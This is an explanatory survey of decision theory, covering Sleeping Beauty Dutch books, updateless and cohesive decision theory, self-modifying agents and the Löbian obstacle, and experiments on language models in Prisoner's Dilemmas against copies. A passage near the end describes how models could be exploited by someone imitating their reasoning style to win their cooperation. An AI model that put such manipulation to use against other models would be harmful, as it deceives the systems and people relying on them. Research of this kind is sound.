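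*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues, 2023) helps extend the pairing from bets to any one-player game with imperfect memory. It studies both combinations, with generalised versions of double halving and thirding, as alternatives to choosing the best plan in advance.

Briggs's pairing makes it hard to settle Beauty's beliefs by betting, because a bet tests her beliefs and her decision theory together. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends ½, accepts the pairing, and concludes that CDT is unsuitable for the problem. A causal theorist can argue just as well from CDT to ⅓. Both arguments assume that being open to a Dutch book makes a halfer irrational, which Schwarz denies in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*.

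### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's assumption about information matters. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a variant of the problem in which halfers and thirders agree but the evidentialist still loses money.

Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering any earlier waking. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can buy a bet that Tuesday's room will be grey, and whenever she wakes in a white or black room she can buy a bet that the two rooms have opposite colours.

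| | Coin says grey | Coin says opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | 22 | −20 |
| Bet in each white or black room | −24 | 9 |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so both causal theorists and evidentialists buy it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three histories remain, each with probability 1/3: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. The probability that the coin came up "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal theorist values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidentialist reasons that she would make the same choice in a black room, since white and black play symmetrical roles. She therefore expects to win 18 in total if the coin came up "opposite", values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2 overall.

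Accepting the second bet in every white and black room has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3 in advance, so a resolute evidentialist would refuse it. An evidentialist who instead decides on waking in the white room rules out the history in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. Betting in a black room loses money only in that history, so she counts the gains from her black-room bets but not the losses.

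She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unappealing, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. A brain scan might even have shown Beauty that colour plays no part in how she decides. He also describes a version without memory loss, in which two psychologically identical Beauties share a bank account and wake in separate rooms. Conitzer does not think the argument extends to lesions or predictors, so an evidentialist could try to restrict EDT to those cases, but he doubts that anyone can do so coherently.

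### Choosing one plan and never revising it

CDT and EDT both fail to keep to the best plan in some cases, so one could have a decision theory evaluate plans instead. Meacham (2010) argues for this in *Binding and Its Consequences*, using a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off. Under either CDT or EDT, if she treats her choices as independent of one another, she eats the whole apple and ends up with −9.

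Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's disaster on her inability to bind herself to stop. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options, just as a traveller with an unpredictable coin does in Death in Damascus. A theory's good advice in that problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in this one. The bad advice would be excusable if every theory led Eve to disaster, but some don't.

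Meacham's own example is *cohesive decision theory*. Let S be a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its value is

Σ P₀(w | S) × u₀(w)

where w ranges over the ways the world might turn out, P₀ gives the agent's initial probabilities, and u₀ gives their initial values. The agent does whatever the strategy with the highest value prescribes for the present problem. This is the evidential version, and a causal version weights the outcomes by what the strategy would bring about. The agent still uses new information, because a strategy can prescribe different acts after different discoveries. What the agent learns never changes the ranking of the strategies.

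The theory permits Eve to stop after a hundred pieces. It also requires you to pay Omega if your initial probabilities make Nesov's game likely enough to matter. McClennen's resolute chooser has no clear reason to pay in the original version, because she hears about the game only after the toss and so never adopted a plan. Meacham's agents need no earlier plan, commitment or willpower, because they do what they *would* have bound themselves to do.

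Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, has the same consequence. Under this theory, your decision affects both what happens if the coin lands heads and what happens if it lands tails.

These theories rank plans using earlier beliefs, so their advice depends on those beliefs. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If p is the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, a plan to pay is worth $4,950(1 − p) on average and a plan to refuse is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. By the time Omega asks for the money, you know you have met Omega, but an updateless agent still uses the earlier p.

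Meacham concedes that using the first probabilities a person ever had would be arbitrary, and prefers those that someone ought to have with no evidence. Nobody knows how to work out how likely Omega and No-mega are without evidence, so the theory gives less guidance here than a reader might infer from the figure of $4,950.

Cohesive decision theory also doesn't account for the agent's predictable failures. Meacham considers an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes that she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

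### Acting against one's present interests

Many philosophers object to these theories mainly because they require people to do things that they know are bad for them now. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, presses this objection against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, a related theory that evaluates an act by what would happen if the theory itself recommended it. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Functional decision theory forbids you to pay, because a person who would refuse is less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once the blackmailer has written: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

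Defenders of these theories reply that people who refuse do better. Schwarz answers that among people already being blackmailed, those who pay the $1 do far better. Refusers do better only if we also count the occasions when nobody blackmailed them. The same disagreement arises over wealth in Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

In another version of Nesov's game, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, and people who always refuse gain nothing. This is a problem for CDT, but an evidentialist will pay if they regard the two results as symmetrical, since paying now is evidence that they would have paid on the other result. Paying is harder to defend in Nesov's original version, because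 it brings the agent nothing once the coin has landed tails.

It also matters who benefits. When the driver keeps to his plan, the benefit goes to a man who is really on the road and may be at the other exit. Paying Omega benefits nobody, because the coin didn't land heads. One commenter replaced the $100 payment with the murder of fifteen people, which the theory would require if the prize on heads had been large enough. Another replied that anyone who seemed to face such a choice had more likely gone insane, which is probably true but doesn't answer the objection. A third said they would commit the murders, provided that Omega could be trusted.

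Schwarz suggests that people can get many of the benefits of a resolute character by caring about different things. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse the blackmailer, and so will rarely be threatened. This would work in Nesov's game only if you cared about how you would have fared on heads, even though you know the coin landed tails.

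## Whether a theory would recommend itself

Agents who expect to meet blackmailers or predictors may have reason to change how they decide, as well as what they care about. They can use the decision theory they already accept to judge whether to change, and that theory recommends itself if they would choose it again.

### Immodest methods and self-effacing theories

Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) raised this question about inductive methods, which are rules for how confident to be in each hypothesis, given the evidence. Anyone who trusts a method can use it to estimate how accurate each method is, including that one. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compares methods to consumer magazines that rate one another. A reader cannot go on completely trusting a magazine that rates a competitor a best buy and itself unacceptable. In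 the same way, trust in an inductive method can be stable only if the method is immodest.

Immodesty is not sufficient. A fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to learn whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees the word "Yes", also has an immodest method. Lewis found too that immodesty can favour a bad method. He studied the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's family of methods, in which people estimate how common each kind of thing is by adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, to their real ones. On Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one value of λ is immodest for any given sample. If everything in the sample is of one kind, that value is 0, so someone who uses the immodest method and has drawn a single red marble must be certain that the next one will be red. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and looked for the fault in the other assumptions.

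The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered theories of rational action that fail such a test. On the self-interest theory, it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. Suppose your car breaks down in a desert, and you promise the only other driver a reward for taking you home. You never act against your own interests, and paying once you are home would be worse for you, so you won't pay. Because you can't lie convincingly, the driver knows this and leaves you in the desert. The self-interest theory therefore implies that you should make yourself trustworthy if you can. If no one could do this without ceasing to believe the theory, it would be *self-effacing*, meaning that everyone who followed it would cause themselves to believe something else.

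### The rule a causal theorist would install

CDT puts its followers in a similar position in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that at 7 a.m. a contestant can fix the rule they will follow, and that some predictors have already filled their boxes while others will do so later. The rule affects the later predictors' guesses, so for those games CDT assigns a value of $90 to fixing on L and $20 to fixing on M. The contestant would therefore pay up to $70 to become someone who takes L in those games. The rule cannot affect boxes filled before 7 a.m. For those, let p be the probability that the predictor foresaw L.

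| | Boxes filled before 7 a.m. | Boxes filled after 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: take L | 100p | 90 |
| Rule: take M | 100p + 10 | 20 |

By CDT's standards, the best rule is therefore to take M if the predictor guessed before 7 a.m. and L if the predictor guessed afterwards. This is "Son-of-CDT", the successor that the LessWrong commenter did not find sane. By the same standards, the rule gains $10 over always taking L in the early games, so if it cost more than that to find out when each predictor guessed, always taking L might be better.

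An early predictor can study the contestant, work out which rule they will install at 7 a.m., and foresee that the successor will take M. Against such predictors the successor makes $20 on average, while someone who was always disposed to take L would make $90. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, says the moment of rewriting is "of magical significance" to the successor. Any agent the successor builds will have the same cut-off, however long ago it was. A contestant whose chance to rewrite came at 8 a.m. instead would have an 8 a.m. cut-off, and would make $70 less on average in every game whose boxes were filled between 7 and 8.

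A causal theorist can say that the cut-off isn't arbitrary, because it marks the limit of what the rewriting could affect. That explains the contestant's choice at 7 a.m. But by noon the successor cannot causally affect what is in either set of boxes. It faces two games with the same payoffs and equally good predictors, and its only reason to treat them differently is the time at which it was rewritten.

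### Evidentialists and plan-choosers

An evidentialist has no reason to install a different rule in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because fixing on L is good news about the boxes whether or not the predictor has already filled them. But EDT doesn't recommend itself in the termite letter case. Before any letter arrives, a homeowner expects to lose $990 more with a rule to pay than with a rule to refuse. She should therefore install the rule to refuse, although EDT favours paying once she has the letter. Oliver's contestant would also do better to install a rule to take L whatever the child reports than to pay $60 to keep him quiet. The rule is worth $90 if the predictor is just as reliable about people with such rules. But it requires taking an empty L over $10 in M, which EDT forbids to anyone who knows the contents.

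The evidentialist's successor theory also has a cut-off, but it depends on what the agent has learned. If a homeowner can choose her rule only after receiving one letter, the best rule according to EDT is to pay in response to that letter and refuse all later ones.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory and updateless decision theory avoid such cut-offs because their followers use fixed initial probabilities to rank whole strategies. These strategies already cover what to do when offered the chance to rewrite oneself. A strategy can prescribe any acts that a new rule could, so an agent gains nothing by rewriting itself if payoffs depend only on what it does in each situation.

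This success is partly like the fortune-teller's, since the agent judges its strategy by the same initial probabilities it used to choose it. Suppose an updateless agent started out 40% confident that it would meet No-mega rather than Omega, enough to make it refuse to pay Omega. If the world in fact contains only Omegas, the agent misses out on an average of $4,950 a game. It will still approve of its strategy after every meeting, because nothing it learns can change how it ranks the strategies.

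### A losing game for every theory

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to build, for any decision theory, a problem in which its followers do worse than someone else. Call the theory XDT. An agent can take either a transparent box or an opaque box. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

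| | XDT permits the opaque box | XDT forbids the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 0 | $2,000 |
| Take the transparent box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, so a follower who takes it gets nothing, and no follower can do better than someone who always takes the transparent box. If what XDT permits depends on the agent's initial beliefs, the recipe can specify those too. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits something, which rules out the strict ratifiability requirement.

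Skalse concludes that there is always a rival that outperforms XDT in some case. It takes a further step to show that XDT fails to recommend itself. Suppose XDT permits exactly one of the boxes, and an agent must choose in advance which rule to follow in this game. Let q be the agent's probability that XDT permits the opaque box, and suppose that choosing a rule neither affects q nor gives evidence about it.

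Follow XDT: 0 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000(1 − q)

Always take the opaque box: 2,000(1 − q)

Always take the transparent box: 1,000

If q is above zero, the rule to take the transparent box is worth more than following XDT. If q is zero, the rule to take the opaque box is worth twice as much. So whatever the agent believes, some other rule has a higher expected payoff, and a theory that ranks rules by expected payoff will select that rule. A theory that permits taking either box can avoid this with a tie, but only if its followers always happen to pick the transparent one.

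### Three replies, and what remains of the condition

Skalse defends the game against the charge of unfairness by pointing out that whoever sets it up doesn't need to know which theory the player follows, and that the payoff depends only on which box the player takes. The boxes also hold the same amounts for everyone, so a causal theorist can't make the usual complaint that the people who got rich had better options. The game doesn't need a predictor, only someone who can work out what XDT permits, which must be possible if anyone is to use XDT.

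Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness would exclude the game. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent does or would behave in it. The contents of Skalse's opaque box depend on XDT's verdict, which has nothing to do with the behaviour of a player who doesn't follow XDT. But Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best in fair problems. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff also depends on boxes that the contestant can't influence. He sees no neutral reading on which functional decision theory always does best. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that the claims about who gets more utility are either vague or implausible.

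Another reply is that followers of different theories aren't facing the same problem. Skalse calls two situations physically equivalent if they have the same options, states and consequences, experientially equivalent if the agents have observed the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents have the same beliefs. A player who knows that they follow XDT can work out what they will do, so their beliefs differ from those of a player with another theory, although the room and the boxes are identical. If only epistemically equivalent situations are comparable, the game is no objection to XDT. But by the same standard, we can't compare a causal theorist with an evidentialist in Newcomb's problem if each knows which theory they follow, because each can infer what is in the boxes. We could compare them if they couldn't predict their own choices, and it is odd for the legitimacy of the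 comparison to depend on that.

One could also hold that XDT gives the right advice even though its followers end up poorer. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, whereas they would get nothing if it permitted the opaque one. A rational choice can turn out worse than a foolish one, just as buying a losing lottery ticket isn't rational merely because the ticket might have won. The comparison is imperfect because Skalse's player has information that logically settles what the opaque box holds. It is also hard to blame the rival who gets $2,000. If the rival also chose correctly, the right choice depends on which theory the chooser follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two players face different problems.

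No theory can be required to recommend itself everywhere, and this can be shown without the recipe. Schwarz imagines somebody who punishes the users of one particular theory, in which case an engineer would be wise to build an agent that uses a different one. The surviving version of the condition covers only environments where payoffs depend on the agent's acts and dispositions to act, and not on any theory's verdict as such. CDT still fails this version, because a Newcomb predictor who guesses after 7 a.m. responds to what the contestant is disposed to do, whatever the reason for that disposition. EDT fails it because of the letters. The plan-choosing theories meet it, as expected, since they were designed to rank dispositions.

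### Trusting a successor that reasons as well as you do

An agent that wants to keep its own rule also needs grounds for trusting the agent it will become. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves of building successors that reason as it does, and those successors approve of building more like themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

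Consider an agent that acts only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the act will achieve its goal. T might be a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, with some facts about the world added. The agent is thinking of building a successor that uses the same test. It can't check the successor's acts one by one, because the successor will meet situations that nobody has foreseen. It has to argue in general terms:

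1. The successor will do something only if T proves that doing it achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can't establish the second step. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. An agent that could prove the second step for every claim φ could therefore prove every claim, including 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the agent can trust the successor's proof of a claim only when it can prove that claim without the successor's help. The obstacle arises even if the successor is the same agent, unchanged, an hour later.

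The agent could use a stronger system than its successor's system T by adding an axiom that whatever T proves is true. The successor must then build its own successor with something weaker than T, and so on. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms runs out after a hundred generations.

Benja Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), describe a way to avoid this decline. They add to T a symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and the assumption that if κ is above zero and T proves a claim about κ, the same claim holds of κ − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the conclusion concerns a smaller number than the proof did. The agent's goal becomes that nothing should go wrong for the next κ steps. Building the successor takes one step, so the agent needs a guarantee for only the remaining κ −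 1, which the assumption provides. Every generation can then use the same system. However, the goal must take this step-by-step form, and the agent must still prove that its acts are safe, which is rarely possible in an uncertain world.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the demand for proof in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes for longer. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later be more than 90% confident of a claim, then under that supposition it is already at least about 90% confident. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because the algorithm never treats its later self as infallible. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the result concerns only beliefs. An agent that trusted its later beliefs completely could still want to replace its later decision rule, as the causal theorist does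 at 7 a.m.

### Whether a true theory can recommend its own replacement

Parfit thinks that a theory can be true, or the best theory, even if people would be better off not believing it. His example is an armed robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The robber will probably kill the family whether he gets the gold or not. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, and since neither threats nor torture can move him, the robber can only flee. On any plausible theory of rationality, it is rational to take the drug, although it leads the man to do things that are irrational on the same theory. So the fact that a theory recommends temporarily abandoning it isn't enough to refute it.

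A rule is not correct just because it was rational to adopt it. In another of Parfit's cases, two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave's best move is to become someone who obviously can't be moved by threats. This ends the slavery until the master forgets the change and demands a coconut on pain of death. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit grants that the slave was right to acquire the disposition but calls the refusal irrational. A causal theorist can describe the successor that takes L in the same way. It was right to install the rule, but the successor forgoes $10 each time it acts on the rule.

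Some philosophers dispute Parfit's view, at least for theories of morality, as *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) does. Lewis's argument about trust doesn't directly support them, because it concerns inductive methods, which aim at accuracy. Someone who trusts a method that rates a rival as more accurate has a reason to think the trusted method's answers wrong. When CDT selects a successor that takes L, the causal theorist learns that the successor will be richer, which gives no reason to think that taking L is correct once the boxes are full. Causal theorists reject the same inference from "richer" to "correct" when evidentialists ask them why they aren't rich.

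So the failure of CDT and EDT to recommend themselves does not show that either is false, but it does limit how each can be defended. A causal theorist who says that people should live by CDT because it makes the most of what they can influence has to add that they can also influence whether they keep following it. People who can't rewrite themselves may find this easy to accept, since they usually can't make the change the theory recommends.

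## Which conditions matter for artificial agents that face predictors

Developers can change a program's decision rule, and they can predict what the program will do by running it. Predictors are therefore much less unusual for software than for people. A company that tests a model before release puts it in situations like those it will meet later and records its choices. Anyone with a copy can do the same, and someone who can only query the program can still estimate how often it makes each choice. Programs also meet copies of themselves, and a copy's choice is evidence about the program's own. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing agents in environments that simulate them and respond to what they would do. It argues that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments.

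Human drivers already respond this way to self-driving cars by cutting in on cautious ones. Suppose a company tests a car that picks at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has picked. Careful days have fewer accidents, so careful driving looks better in the trial. If the company then sells a fleet of careful cars, other drivers learn that they can cut in, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. This effect doesn't show up in the trial, because other drivers' expectations stay the same throughout it.

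### What a learner settles on

The car example comes from a 2021 paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior in response. The learners in the paper estimate the average reward from each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. A learner's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action. In a Newcomblike environment, the reward depends on the policy as well as on the action.

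In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not how each random draw will turn out. One box always holds 5. The opaque box holds 10 if she predicts that the learner will take only that box. Let p be the probability that the learner takes only the opaque box. She predicts this choice with probability p.

Average reward for the opaque box alone: 10p

Average reward for both boxes: 10p + 5

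Average reward for the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box (p = 1), which earns 10 a round. But at every value of p the learner finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more, so it takes both more often, until p is close to 0 and it earns about 5. Bell and colleagues study learners that keep exploring and whose estimates become accurate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy is ratifiable, meaning that no action does better, given that policy, than the ones the learner takes.

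The learner ends up making the choice CDT recommends without having any beliefs about causes. If the predictor could foresee the action itself, including any random draw, the learner would find about 10 whenever it took one box and about 5 whenever it took both, so it would end up making the choice EDT recommends. The same learning rule therefore agrees with CDT or EDT depending on what the predictor can foresee.

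In Death in Damascus, let d be the learner's probability of going to Damascus, and let the reward for avoiding Death be 10. The average reward is 10(1 − d) in Damascus and 10d in Aleppo, so the policy's average reward is 20d(1 − d), which peaks at 5 when d = ½. Many learners take the action with the highest estimated reward 99% of the time and explore otherwise. Such a learner's d is always 0.99 or 0.01, so its average reward is 20 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.2 a round. It also never settles on a city, because it finds by exploring that the other city is better, switches, and then finds the same thing again.

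A *softmax* learner does better. It chooses each action with a probability that rises with the action's estimated value, and it becomes less random over time. Bell and colleagues tried one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, going there is worth 10 − 5a on average and going to Damascus is worth 10a. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and the best one, worth about 6.7 a round. The learner reliably reached this policy as long as its randomness decreased slowly enough.

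Every environment whose rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy takes each action equally often. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to that policy, its estimates push it away, and Bell and colleagues prove that with probability 1 the learner never settles. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, if the reward is 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Some of their simulated learners kept switching between actions, and each phase lasted longer than the one before.

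### Two kinds of regret

Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what some benchmark would have earned. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero. In ordinary problems it makes little difference whether the benchmark is the best action, given the situations that actually arose, or the best policy. In Newcomb's problem the two conflict. Suppose the predictor is accurate, and a learner earns 10 when it takes one box and 5 when it takes both. If it takes one box in a fraction p of rounds, it earns an average of 5 + 5p a round. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, so the learner's regret against that policy is 5 − 5p a round. But the boxes were already filled when it chose, so taking both would have earned 5 more in each round where it took one. Its regret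 against the best action is therefore 5p a round. The two regrets add up to 5 a round, so they cannot both grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

A causal theorist will want the learner to minimise the first kind, and an evidentialist the second. The problem is worse for a predictable learner in Death in Damascus. If Death always goes where the learner does, the learner earns nothing, though one of the two cities would have earned it 10 in at least half of the rounds. The learner then can't be guaranteed low regret against the best action unless it can randomise in a way that Death can't foresee.

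### Preparing for the worst case

One alternative is to compare policies directly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism does this for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented it as a learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them, and elsewhere keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It scores each policy by its expected reward under the hypothesis least favourable to that policy, then follows the policy with the highest score.

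When the agent learns something that rules out some possible histories, it keeps the value its policy would have earned in them and adds it to later calculations as a constant. This is meant to keep its choices dynamically consistent. Counterfactual mugging shows why this matters, because the reason to pay Omega comes entirely from a result of the coin toss that the agent has ruled out.

Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. These are a tenth of the amounts in the game with boxes L and M, so taking one box again pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. Its designers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues contend that it takes one box for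 the correct reason, unlike an evidentialist. The test can't show this, because an evidentialist would make the same choices.

Another test, without a predictor, shows more clearly what the worst-case rule adds. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The table gives the median regret at the end of a run, relative to the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in. The Bayesian agents choose the lever with the highest expected reward, averaged over their hypotheses.

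| | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian agent | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian agent with the right probability of risk | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian agent that thinks 1% of worlds are risky | 609.6 | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky setting, the mistaken Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the other two. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had. The method therefore suits a designer who fears a badly wrong prior more than a steady loss of reward. So far it works only for one-step problems with a few outcomes, and the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

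### Learning which offers pay

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the usual conditions on a single choice with a condition on learning. It begins with a simpler relative of the Adversarial Offer, in which option a₀ pays ½ for certain, and option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses a₀ in this problem and nothing otherwise. No deterministic agent can both know everything that follows logically from its code and always take the better option here. If it takes a₀, it knows that a₁ is better, and if it takes a₁, it knows that a₀ is better.

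Their agent therefore doesn't need to know its own choices in advance. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its own estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent tests its advice often enough to build up an ever-worsening record of broken promises.

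One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among its hypotheses in each round. The winner chooses the agent's option, pays the amount it promised and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each receives a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again.

Suppose a hypothesis recommends a₀ and promises a reward of ½. The promised reward always arrives, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times and must come to expect at least ½. Since the agent's estimates can't stay above its rewards, it must earn at least ½ on average, and only a₀ yields that much. More generally, if the agent can easily identify an option that yields at least a certain reward whenever chosen, it will earn at least that much on average. In the Adversarial Offer, keeping the dollar never loses money, so the agent's average loss goes to zero. In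 Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money, but it holds only in the long run, after any number of early mistakes, and covers only choices among the options available once an offer has arrived. Suppose an infallible blackmailer keeps sending the letter about termites. The hypothesis that recommends paying correctly predicts a loss of only $1,000 each time, so the agent learns to pay, like the evidentialist homeowner, and ends up poorer than an agent that refuses.

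The criterion also doesn't determine what two such agents do when they meet. In a Prisoner's Dilemma they can learn to cooperate, unlike learners that minimise regret against the best action. But they can also settle on almost any other pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself.

### What language models do

A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Suppose each player can give up one point so that the other gets two. Under CDT, a player should keep the point, since keeping it is one point better whatever the other does. Suppose also that the other player makes the same choice with probability b, and otherwise keeps the point. Giving up the point then has an expected value of b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 and keeping it is worth 0, so an evidentialist gives it up if b is above ½.

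In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine behaved roughly as the evidentialist does. They defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached some point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80% but never at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so small differences mean little.

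A second model classified the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning. Self-interest was prominent throughout, and concern for the total welfare of both players was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, peaking at 96% of the reasoning. The models mostly seem to have cooperated because they calculated that it would benefit them, though written reasoning may not show every cause of a choice.

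Kundu and colleagues also describe an equilibrium for players who expect each other player to copy a change of strategy with probability b. With b = 0 it is the usual Nash equilibrium, and with b = 1 it is the best strategy that everyone can share. For n players, the equilibrium payoff falls short of that best strategy's payoff by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs. At b = 0.95, this bound is 5% for two players but 37% for ten. Cooperation was also much harder for the language models when there was more than one other player.

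Some of the results suggest that these models would be easy to exploit. Two of them responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. Three cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Models that judged similarity themselves, by reading another model's reasoning, systematically rated that model as highly similar to themselves. Someone who can imitate a model's style of reasoning might therefore collect the model's two points without giving anything back.

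Broader tests cover models' stated views as well as their choices. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models view EDT more favourably. The trend holds across developers, but nobody has established its cause. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. In one informal test, Anthropic's Fable model took both boxes by default but one box when told to ignore what philosophers think.

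Training can also push models the other way. Suppose a training method compares each answer with a group of answers from the same model and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a fraction c of the group pays the point, paying scores 2c − 1 and keeping scores 2c. Keeping always scores one point more, so training favours it, even though the group's average score is c and falls to zero as everyone stops paying. The same process led the learner in Newcomb's problem to take both boxes.

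Researchers tried this on Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. The training made it 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked in the abstract. On a set of 130 questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT, and two changed the other way. The training environments were deliberately simple, so the size of the effect in commercial training is unknown.

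Oesterheld (2019) analyses agents that try to maximise a score, which an overseer bases on the expected utility of their actions. Such an agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. A developer may therefore instil a decision theory without having chosen one.

### Will capable agents stop being exploitable?

Yudkowsky and others have argued that developers won't need to choose, because capable agents will all come to act as if they were maximising expected utility. They reason that agents whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory will accept series of trades that leave them worse off, and that training, competition or self-modification will remove such weaknesses.

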